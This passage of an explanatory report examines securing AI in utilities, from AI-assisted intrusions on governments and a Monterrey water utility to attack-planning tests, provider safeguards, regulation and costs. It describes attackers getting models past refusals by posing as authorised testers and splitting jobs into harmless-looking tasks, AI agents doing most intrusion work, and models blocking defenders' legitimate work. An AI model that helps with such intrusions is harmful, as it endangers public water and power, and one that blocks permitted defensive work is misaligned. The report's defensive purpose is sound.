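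False alarms also limit what a utility can automate. It could not sensibly let the grid detector disconnect anything, because the detector would raise about 58 false alarms a day. A narrower trigger, such as a login from an unknown computer followed by an attempt to change the dose, would go off far less often. Someone who learned the trigger could still set it off to cause disruption, which is another reason to authorise only actions that the plant can tolerate at any hour.

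Alrich's first rule allows this as long as the trigger is fixed logic, because a person has already made the decision and the software works like a relay. If an AI detector judges whether the conditions apply, a strict reading of the rule forbids it. There is a good case for an exception when a mistaken response would only interrupt remote maintenance for an evening. That case does not extend to the chlorine dose, because a mistake there could hurt people and the operator usually has time to walk to the drums.

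## Attacks made with the attacker's own AI

Suppose a contractor connected the town's dosing PLC to a cellular modem to service it from home, and never changed the factory password. An intruder can find that modem with an internet scanning service, log in to the PLC and change the chlorine dose. None of the limits on the town's agent apply to the intruder. If the intruder uses an AI model to write the software that sends the command, the utility can't restrict that model either.

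Investigators have documented several intrusions in which attackers used their own AI. Other attacks on industrial equipment, some of them more damaging, have not been shown to involve AI.

### Agents that broke into companies and governments

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that intruders were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. In a report that November, the company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including looking for weak points, testing stolen passwords and sorting the data it took. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps.

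The attackers relied mostly on standard, freely available security-testing programs. Claude sometimes hindered them by reporting passwords that did not work. The known damage was stolen information, and Anthropic reported no interference with industrial equipment. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the attackers claimed to work for a security firm doing defensive tests and split the job into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

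In early July 2026, a team of AI agents spent about four days breaking into government systems in Taiwan. Dream, an Israeli security company, recovered the operators' working files and published its findings in August. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), up to eight agents worked at once, each on its own target or technique. They mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. During the campaign, they searched for new methods suited to the systems they had found and discarded seven false findings.

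The agents got in through ordinary weaknesses. Developers had left test pages reachable, and many employees used passwords that followed a pattern based on their staff numbers. The agents could then use 84 of the 85 accounts to enter internal systems, because the shared login service did not require a second proof of identity. Taiwan's digital ministry issued its first advisories on 20 July, after the four days were over.

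Dream did not name the government, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan, according to *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026). The ministry later confirmed the intrusion. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the operators wrote in Chinese, but that Dream has not linked the campaign to a state or a known group.

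The label "fully autonomous" also goes further than the ministry's description of a hybrid operation combining conventional hacking with AI agents. Diana Kelley, head of information security at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that people appear to have chosen the initial targets and objectives. Most of the detailed figures come from Dream, which works with governments and infrastructure operators and benefits when they worry about such attacks.

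Press reports disagree about whether the agents also broke into energy companies. Lagonsin writes that the operation "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. SecureWorld's more detailed report says the agents then scanned these organisations for the same kinds of weakness. The stolen accounts and personnel records came from the government. Neither report describes anything taken from an energy company or any access to its equipment, so the evidence suggests that the agents probed these companies but does not establish a breach.

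### The water utility in Monterrey

Another intruder came closer to industrial equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a still unidentified attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government bodies, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the utility intrusion, most of them AI-written scripts.

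According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the plant and the office. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in OT and had given Claude no background on it, but Claude identified the server as a possible way into the plant and rated it a valuable target. It then read the server vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the plant.

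Only one password protected that server. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) attributes the attempt's failure to the utility's decent password habits. The intruder did steal data from the office systems.

Dragos found no new attack techniques in the scripts. The advantage was speed. Claude identified the server within hours of getting into the office network, while a person mapping an unfamiliar network by hand would typically take much longer. A utility therefore has less time to notice intruders in its email system before they start looking for the pumps.

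### Siemens controllers and American waterworks

In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (advisory AA26-231A), which warns of attackers who use AI to write software for breaking into Siemens controllers. The scripts look like ordinary monitoring tools but can read and change a controller's memory. According to the advisory, the attackers look for controllers that are reachable from the internet and run outdated software or still have default login settings. AI helps them turn public information about known flaws into working scripts and revise the scripts quickly.

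The agencies list water and energy among the most targeted sectors. They have seen attackers read and write controller data, which they assess is likely preparation for later disruption. The advisory describes possible damage, such as broken equipment and interrupted services, but does not report any cases of it.

The targeted models include controllers built for safety functions. If the town ran its chlorine cut-off as a program on one of these controllers, and that controller shared a network with the dosing PLC, a single intruder might change the dose and disable the cut-off.

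The same month, CISA disclosed that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems at US water utilities in July. The most common target was a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem, often with a default or weak password, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The targeted systems were in at least 12 states and included 30 community water systems in Minnesota in late July. CISA found no significant disruption. In some towns, however, attackers affected the water pressure and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution, as Sabin reported in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026).

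Little evidence ties AI to these attacks. In SecureWorld's account, the remarks about AI come from outside security companies, not CISA. Sabin points out that the AI-written scripts target a kind of device that was also central to the water attacks. This makes a connection plausible but doesn't show that anyone used the scripts at a waterworks in July.

The attackers may not have needed AI. Since at least March 2026, US agencies have been following another campaign against programmable logic controllers, including some at water systems, and they believe an Iran-affiliated group is behind it. Help Net Security reports that these attackers installed the manufacturer's configuration software and connected to exposed controllers. The FBI found that they had copied project files and altered the data on operators' screens. If this happened at the town utility, an operator could see a normal chlorine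 level while the real one was dangerous, which is another reason for the weekly test with a handheld kit.

### Shutdowns and fires with no known use of AI

Also in August, the Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. According to Sabin, the newspaper found no effect on Britain's wider power supply. The type of plant and the devices the attackers reached remain unknown, so it is unclear which weakness let them in. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, a security company, has medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the US water attacks, but even if he is right, that doesn't show whether they used AI.

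Attackers did more visible damage in France in October. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that they changed the defrost settings on exposed refrigeration controllers in hundreds of shops. According to Martin's *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026), France counted about 700 affected shops and at least 15 fires. French authorities blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard that US agencies also call CyberAv3ngers. They found that it had targeted several small hydroelectric plants at the same time, causing moderate disruption. Martin's account of the French findings does not mention any use of AI in the sabotage.

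| Attack | AI's documented part | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Most of the intrusion work | None reported |
| Monterrey water utility, early 2026 | Much of the technical work; spotted a route to the plant | None found |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Much of the intrusion work | None reported |
| Siemens controllers, 2026 | Wrote scripts | None reported |
| US waterworks, July 2026 | None established | Pressure changes in some towns |
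| British power plant, summer 2026 | None established | Four-day shutdown |
| French shops and hydroelectric plants, October 2026 | None established | Fires, spoiled food, moderate disruption to power sites |

So far, the attacks in which the use of AI is well documented have stolen data or prepared for further attacks, and those that affected equipment have no established link to AI. This pattern may partly reflect gaps in the evidence. A utility can see the commands that reach its controller, but not how the attacker prepared them. Investigators learned how much AI had done in Taiwan and Monterrey because they recovered the attackers' files, and in the 2025 campaign because Anthropic could read its own records.

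### The knowledge needed to break a plant

Sending commands to a controller has been easy for years, but doing serious damage usually takes some understanding of the machinery, which attackers often lack. Help Net Security contrasts two cases from a review by the security company Kaspersky. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder set the valves of a refrigeration system so that liquid flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. The makers of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment plants, wanted to raise chlorine levels, but they left the relevant part unfinished, and a mistake elsewhere in the code made the malware delete itself.

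At the town utility, an intruder looking at the PLC's memory would see rows of numbers, one of which is the chlorine dose. An intruder who had never worked at a waterworks might change the wrong number, or choose a value that the second chlorine meter would detect immediately.

A language model can supply some of the missing knowledge, as Claude did in Monterrey when it explained the value of a server that the intruder had overlooked. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) argues that as industrial companies use AI for more OT tasks, the tools are accumulating knowledge that attackers will one day exploit. It expects AI to soon close the gap between today's mass attackers and the few who have damaged plants. Monterrey supports only the first step of this forecast, since recognising a valuable server is much easier than working out how to damage the systems behind it.

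### Frenos' test of ten models

In October 2026, the security company Frenos published a test of how well AI models can plan attacks on industrial systems. It gave ten models information about potential targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. Sabin reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026) that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan.

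| Models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The three best models | Roughly 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The best open-weight model did better than three of the frontier models, so an attacker who avoids commercial services does not necessarily get a worse planner. Repeated attempts also help. If each attempt had an independent 36.2% chance of success, three attempts would give about a 74% chance of at least one workable plan. The real gain would be smaller, because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons and the attacker would still have to recognise the workable plan.

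Frenos measured only how well the models planned attacks. A real attacker would first have to gather the information about the target that Frenos supplied, then carry out the plan on equipment that may not behave as expected. However, Harry Thomas, who co-founded Frenos, said that the company guided the models with a fairly simple setup and that a better one could have raised their scores. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that refuses to plan an attack may score the same as one that tries and fails, but an attacker may be able to persuade the one that refused.

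Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison or tell which providers need to improve. The company also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a service that simulates attacks on OT, as it announced in CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*. Plant operators who fear AI-planned attacks are its natural customers.

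### Tests on real equipment

Booz Allen, a consulting firm that also sells security services, let AI models carry out attacks, rather than only plan them, on an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one measurement, they went from a compromised system at the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes. They also moved physical equipment and adapted when something blocked them. These results are stronger evidence of ability than a written plan, but they do not show how often a real plant's defences would hold.

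The security company Forescout used AI to adapt an existing attack on one PLC model so that it worked on another. According to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*, this took about eight and a half hours and $536 in AI fees. The fee is low, but it doesn't cover the work of the experts who had to steer the AI away from dead ends and false leads, and an intruder without such experts could not have got the same result for that amount.

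The UK AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, built two test networks, one to simulate a 32-step attack on a company and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose steadily each time the computing time was multiplied and showed no sign of levelling off, so an attacker who can pay for more computing time can get further with the same model.

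Dragos, writing about the Monterrey case, cautioned against hype. In its investigations, it had not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and it judged that the models of the time offered no new abilities specific to OT. The October tests suggest that its judgement of the models may not last. Laboratory results cannot settle what attackers do in practice, but the public record so far agrees with what Dragos saw.

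### What model providers can do

A company that runs a model for its customers can refuse a harmful request, check who is asking, restrict its most capable models and look for misuse.

Refusal is the weakest of these when a model has no information except what the attacker tells it. In Taiwan, the models refused to carry out attack steps until the operators described the whole operation as an authorised penetration test, in which a company hires someone to break into its systems and report the flaws. The attackers in the 2025 campaign made a similar claim to Claude. A criminal may make the same requests as a penetration tester, but without the system owner's permission.

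If AI models refused every suspicious request, they would also hurt defenders. In July, for example, commercial models blocked the work of Hugging Face's investigators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that many cyber capabilities are dual-use (useful for both attack and defence), so developers have to weigh the benefits to defenders as well as the risks.

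A provider can check a customer's claim to be an authorized tester by asking for proof of identity and of the system owner's consent, outside the conversation with the model. It can then reserve the model's strongest hacking abilities for customers who pass. This makes lying harder, because the attacker needs a convincing front company or a stolen account. It also burdens honest users, and a waterworks with no security staff may find it harder to qualify than a large bank.

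Detection is based on behaviour, so it doesn't depend on what the user claims. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had found and disrupted a Russia-linked group using Claude against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company gave no figures for the scale of misuse, so outsiders can't tell whether the company catches most attackers or only a few. Detection also comes after misuse has begun. In this case, the hackers had already compromised several hotel Wi-Fi providers.

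AI also makes dangerous users harder to identify. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared a year of real attacks with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. They question the traditional assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or range of techniques, is a good measure of risk. If a beginner can use AI to carry out an expert's techniques, a provider has to look at what a user is trying to achieve and against whom.

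Attackers whose accounts are banned may switch to other AI tools. In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to CyberAv3ngers, which had used ChatGPT to look up default PLC passwords and draft scripts for industrial protocols. Two years later, the security company Recorded Future found AI software on servers that the group's operators probably use. According to IntelFusions, the software included chat applications for Persian speakers and a gateway that connects to several AI models at once. Some of the group's servers had also communicated with infrastructure that hosts Claude, although Recorded Future has not confirmed any misuse. If the gateway passes requests to models on the group's own machines, no provider can detect them.

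### Models and tools that nobody can recall

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer doesn't see their requests and can't cut off their access. The user can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests. The developer's influence is largely limited to the period before release, when it can test the model's hacking ability and decide whether to publish the weights. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* covers such tests and the thresholds for adding safeguards. One developer's tests and safeguards don't stop attackers from using a capable model that another developer has already released.

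ARTEX is an open-source AI agent that carries out break-ins largely by itself. GitHub no longer hosts it, but The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers have found 8,427 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal.

That total counts addresses over time, many of them short-lived. IntelFusions reports 2,978 servers for 19 November, twice as many as a month earlier, and only about one in six had stayed up for the full 30 days. Companies also use such tools to test their own defences, so a server running ARTEX is not proof of an attack. But some attackers clearly use them. CISA has published a guide to defending against ARTEX and similar tools after incidents at government bodies and infrastructure organisations, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking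 frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026).

An open-source agent still needs a model to make its decisions, and that model may be a commercial one. If so, the provider can cut off the agent's access, even though nobody can withdraw the agent's code. The operators of the Taiwan attack used two freely available agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, but the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT points out that the model behind them is unknown, so it is unclear whether a provider could have noticed and stopped the campaign.

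### Closing the ordinary openings

A utility can't control the attacker's model, but it can remove the weaknesses the model would find. The table shows how this applies to the town.

| Measure at the waterworks | Case in which it could have helped | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Take PLCs off the internet | US waterworks, Siemens controllers | Routes through the office network |
| Replace default and predictable passwords | US waterworks, Taiwan | Passwords that someone steals |
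| Require a second proof of identity | Taiwan | Flaws in the login software itself |
| Separate the office and plant networks | Monterrey, had the passwords failed | Servers and firewalls that connect the two |
| Watch for unexpected changes to controllers | Siemens controllers | Harm done before anyone responds |

The town should first find out what is exposed. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that owners who rely on outside contractors may not know that their controllers are reachable. The town should list every PLC, its software version and every way to connect to it. Someone should also walk round the plant looking for modems, because an old diagram will not show one that a contractor added later. Attackers are already looking for exposed devices. Help Net Security reports that Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices between September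 and November 2025, aimed at 14,426 addresses in 70 countries.

If the contractor still needs remote access, the connection should go through the supervised broker described earlier. The five agencies also advise requiring multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity, for all remote access to OT. The town can also set a password on the PLC and turn on its write protection, so that someone who can read the dose can't automatically change it. Staff should install security updates, but only after testing them away from the running plant.

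Separating the office and plant networks prevents an attacker from using a stolen office password to reach the plant network. The agencies recommend a buffer zone between the two networks, with no direct route between them, and one-way gateways for the historian where suitable. The devices that enforce the separation also need protection. Between August and October 2026, Recorded Future saw servers linked to CyberAv3ngers scanning or trying to exploit a common make of firewall in six Middle Eastern countries. IntelFusions repeats Recorded Future's advice to accept administrator logins only from known addresses.

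In April 2026, the US government published guidance on applying zero trust to OT. Under zero trust, the system checks who is making each request, from which device and with what permission, even when the request comes from inside the network. At the waterworks, the billing clerk's computer would have no access to the dosing PLC even if both were on the same cable. The gateway described earlier would make these checks for an old PLC. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens, quoted by SecureWorld, argues for dividing networks finely enough that an intruder cannot move between parts or manipulate critical operations at scale.

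Some intruders will still get through. Dragos expects that defences that only try to keep attackers out will become less effective as models improve, and urges operators to watch traffic inside the plant network. In a small plant, unusual activity can be easy to define. For example, the dosing PLC should receive new settings only from the operator's computer, so a command from any other machine is suspicious. The five agencies also suggest looking for configuration changes without a matching work order and for controller traffic outside working hours.

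If an intruder needed only the 16 minutes that Booz Allen measured, an employee half an hour's drive away would arrive too late to respond to an alarm. This strengthens the case for the town to authorise defensive actions in advance, such as closing suppliers' remote connections. Recorded Future likewise suggests letting software make narrow, reversible blocks by itself, because a list of attack servers that staff update weekly is out of date within days.

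The town should also keep an offline copy of each PLC's program. Staff can compare the running program with the copy to look for tampering, and restore the program from the copy if they find any. Until then, they may have to run the plant by hand. The British power plant was reportedly shut for four days, but in a SANS Institute survey cited in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), only 15% of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

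## Rules, costs and who can apply the measures

The security agencies' AI guidance of December 2025 and May 2026 is voluntary, so a waterworks faces no penalty under it for connecting an AI agent directly to the chlorine pump. Legal duties come from other sources, and many of them fall on equipment manufacturers.

| Rule | Who it applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for AI that protects infrastructure | Makers and users of the AI | Start on 2 December 2027 |
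| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software | Reporting duties in force; main duties start on 11 December 2027 |
| US grid security standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | In force |
| US cybersecurity checks for waterworks | State inspectors and public water systems | Withdrawn in 2023 |
| White House accord with AI companies | The companies that signed | Voluntary |

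### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its strictest duties, short of a ban, on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include safety components used in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months, mainly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by the time of the update. Makers who follow a published standard are presumed to comply with the law, but for now they have to interpret most of the requirements themselves.

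The requirements resemble the agencies' advice. Makers must use training and test data that meet quality criteria. The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned data and models. The Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to override it and stop it in a safe state. For the town's learned pump controller, that would mean handing control of the pumps to the backup program, because an AI that only stopped sending commands could leave the pumps running.

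The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation using the AI to provide competent oversight, manage the data it feeds in, keep logs for at least six months and report incidents. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. The town would need to record who reviews a dose, what that person may refuse, when they must step in and whom they call next.

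Legal scholars doubt that the AI Act's wording is good enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in its provisions on both subjects. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the rule that makers must help overseers stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI, arguing that the law's focus on makers neglects how design and working conditions cause the problem. An on-screen warning could satisfy a duty to raise awareness even if the operator had too many requests to review each one carefully.

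### Which systems the AI Act covers

Whether these duties apply depends partly on who uses the AI. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the user must be an organisation its government has designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same dosing software could therefore be classed as high-risk at a city's water company but fall outside these rules in a small town, even though a wrong dose is just as dangerous there.

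To be high-risk, the AI must also have a safety function. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, classifies an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk. A tool that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline is not, provided that separate safety systems keep working. AI used only for cybersecurity is not high-risk either. The line is hard to draw for power grids, where a detector of unusual data is high-risk if it supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown, but not if it flags the data for an operator to check.

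The town's agent is a borderline case. Its purpose is to save work, which suggests that it does not have a safety function. However, the July 2026 amendment also counts AI whose failure would endanger health, and a wrong chlorine dose could do that. The agent's maker could reply that the operator and the second chlorine meter protect the public from the agent's errors. The Commission accepts a similar argument for software that warns grid operators of outages. If it accepted this one, the operator's approval would help exempt the agent from the rules meant to make such approval effective. The consultation on the draft guidelines closed before the amendment became law, so the final version may decide this differently.

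Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Other laws still apply in the meantime. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* lists NIS2, which is the EU's general cybersecurity law for essential services, as well as energy law and the EU's law on resilient infrastructure. NIS2 mostly exempts small organisations.

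### Duties on equipment makers

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including PLCs that contain no AI. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists secure-by-design development among the Act's aims. The main duties start in December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

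Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe security incident. Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for an incident. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that manufacturers must also inform users about flaws, updates and how long support will last.

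A controller can easily outlast its maker's support. ScanDog's *CRA Obligations for Manufacturers*, a security vendor's guide, gives the minimum support period as five years, shorter for products expected to last less than that and longer for long-lived ones. After support ends, the maker must still report exploited flaws but no longer has to fix them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. If the town ran a PLC for 15 years with ten years of support, it would depend on its own protections for the last five. It should compare the support period with the planned life before buying.

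### Power and water in the United States

American power companies already have binding cybersecurity rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes them and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves and enforces them, with fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The rules cover access to control systems, changes to their configuration and risks from suppliers, and are stricter where a failure would affect more of the grid. They apply to computer systems with or without AI, so a company that gave an AI agent access to a grid control centre would still have to follow them. They mostly don't cover the local lines that carry power to homes.

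Waterworks have no equivalent. A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to electronic systems, and to prepare an emergency plan, but it does not prescribe particular protections. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to go further by telling states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of public water systems.

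Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had created new obligations without the required public consultation and had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. They also objected to the burden on small systems. A federal appeals court suspended the policy in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it that October because of the legal challenges, Sabin reports. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of whether the checks would have made waterworks safer.

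The White House accord of September 2026 does not fill this gap. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. These voluntary commitments cover the companies' own controls and place no duty on a power or water utility. A utility could benefit indirectly if they helped the developer of its agent find a fault sooner.

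### Making the principles part of a contract

A buyer can make voluntary advice binding on its supplier through contract terms. The first column below lists the terms CISA and its partners suggest, and the other columns apply them to the town's next set of pumps.

| Contract term | What the supplier would promise | How the town could check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of embedded AI | A list of every AI feature, what it can change and where its model runs | Compare the list with the connections the pumps try to make |
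| A switch to disable it | The operator can turn the AI off and keep normal pump control | Run the pumps for a day with it off |
| Operation without the vendor's cloud | The pumps work without an internet connection | Disconnect them during the acceptance test |
| Limits on data use | No training on the town's readings without permission; agreed storage and encryption | Require a right to audit, since the town cannot see the supplier's servers |
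| Notice of faults | Prompt warning of any sign that the AI may give bad advice or act wrongly | Name a contact on each side and send a test notice |

The fault notice should cover more than security flaws. The operator needs to know if a model recommends too little chlorine in cold weather, even if an attacker couldn't exploit the fault. The limit on data use has to be in place before the supplier receives any readings, because a model can retain patterns from its training data after someone deletes the original files. The strictest limits should apply to network diagrams and control logic, which stay useful to an attacker for years.

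Lee (2026), who heads Dragos, notes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that an AI supplier could fail and its service could disappear overnight. Lee advises asking for warranties and commitments to continue the service. A bankrupt company may not honour either, so the town also needs its own copy of the settings and a way to run the pumps without the supplier.

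European buyers should be careful about changing an AI product's purpose, because under the AI Act an organisation that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes on the maker's duties. The original maker must normally help by providing documents and technical access, but the amended law removes that obligation if the maker clearly ruled out such a change. If the town gave an office assistant control of a safety function after its maker had ruled this out, the town could have the maker's duties without a right to the information it needed to meet them.

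A large power company can refuse to buy until it gets these terms, but a town that wants one agent usually has to accept the standard contract. The town would do better to buy jointly with neighbouring utilities or choose a version that a supplier has already built for a more demanding customer.

### Staff, equipment and lost convenience

Suppose the town utility has three employees who each work 1,800 hours a year. The hours below are illustrative assumptions and include any work by contractors. They cover 48 dose proposals a year at 20 minutes each, a weekly chlorine test, a monthly tank measurement and two half-day exercises for all three employees.

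| Task | Hours, first year | Hours, each later year |
|---|---|---|
| List controllers and connections; remove exposed modems | 24 | 8 |
| Replace passwords and add a second proof of identity | 16 | 6 |
| Install and maintain a one-way data link and a PLC gateway | 40 | 12 |
| Set and audit the agent's permissions | 30 | 24 |
| Read the drums and check dose proposals | 16 | 16 |
| Test chlorine and tank level by hand | 19 | 19 |
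| Practise running the plant without AI | 24 | 24 |
| Test and install security updates | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 193 | 133 |

The measures take under 4% of the staff's time in the first year. Even if they took twice that, the hours alone would not prevent the plant from adopting them. It may be harder to find someone who can configure a gateway without stopping the chlorine pump, and a contractor with that skill will charge more for it. Most of the work would be necessary even at a plant without AI. The town's own use of AI adds only the work on the agent's permissions and part of the work on the data link and the exercises.

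The town has three full-time employees, too few to keep someone on watch day and night. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes more than four, even without allowing for holidays. The town can pay for a shared monitoring service or authorise a few automatic defensive actions in advance, but someone still has to be able to reach the plant.

A large power company usually has its own security specialists and a control room staffed day and night. Its difficulty is the number of sites. If listing the equipment took 24 hours of work at each of 400 substations, that task alone would occupy more than five people for a year. But the company can spread the cost over a million customers and reuse one tested design at many sites.

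Compliance costs per customer also depend on a utility's size. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. The figure is second-hand and may not fit a waterworks. A utility bearing that cost alone would spend about €12 to €20 per customer if it had 2,000 customers, but only 2 to 4 cents if it had a million. A maker that sold the same system to 100 utilities could spread the cost at roughly €240 to €400 per buyer, which is a practical argument for placing most duties on makers.

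Monitoring is another expense that may pay for itself. Lee reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive OT monitoring contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring. Organisations that can afford it probably also have more security staff, so it may account for only part of the difference.

The measures also remove some conveniences, such as one-click dose changes, unannounced remote maintenance and AI control from the cloud. The agencies accept this loss. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) summarises the May guidance as saying that organisations should, for now, put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

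The town may not need an agent. CISA and its partners advise checking first whether established technology would do the job. For chlorine dosing, the ordinary software that checks the agent's proposals against the drum reading could replace the agent, and forged emails could not affect it. The town could still use an agent for other paperwork, provided that agent had no part in dosing.

### Help for smaller organisations

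Much of the help that governments announced in 2026 consists of explanations and simpler paperwork. The Commission's July guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act contains 67 practical examples, along with flowcharts for small companies. The amended AI Act introduces a simplified documentation form for smaller makers and requires the Commission and member states to support staff training. The US agencies' advisories are free, including the August instructions for protecting Siemens controllers.

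This reduces the time a utility or its supplier spends working out what to do, but they still have to install a gateway and pay someone to watch for alarms. American utilities may have less practical support than before, since Sabin reports recent federal cuts to cybersecurity resources and uncertainty over grants to state and local governments. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys told Sabin that this leaves communities more vulnerable.

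### The case for and against binding rules

American water utilities have been given voluntary security advice for years. Senator Angus King warned Congress in 2021 that their weaknesses were extremely dangerous. Five years later, attackers were still finding controllers connected to the internet with default passwords. A utility that neglects security saves money, while its customers bear much of the harm. Manufacturers are also tempted to neglect security, because buyers can rarely tell whether a product is secure. A legal minimum for security would stop careful companies from losing business to cheaper, careless ones. It would also protect small buyers who cannot negotiate.

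Opponents can point to Europe, where lawmakers set a date for the AI duties before the standards existed, then had to postpone the duties. Detailed rules for AI agents could be out of date by the time they applied. They could also lead a three-person utility to spend its limited hours on documents instead of on the modem in the pump house. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Sabin that advisories alone will not keep pace with attackers, but he also blamed slow budgets and multi-year legislation for giving attackers the advantage, a problem that applies to new laws as much as to advice.

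These objections are much stronger against detailed rules on how to build and supervise AI than against a ban on default passwords or on controllers that anyone can reach from the internet. Such a ban would remain useful whichever model an attacker used, and an inspector could check compliance in an afternoon. The EPA's withdrawn policy would have added cybersecurity to inspections that states already carry out. Congress could remove the main legal objection by giving the agency clear authority, but small towns would still need money to fix the problems inspectors found.

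## Estimating how much risk the measures remove

A town with three employees can't adopt every measure at once, so it would help to know how much harm each one prevents. Process engineers have a standard method for estimating how often a set of protections will fail, but it is better suited to equipment failures, such as worn valves, than to people deliberately trying to get past the protections.

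### Layer-of-protection analysis

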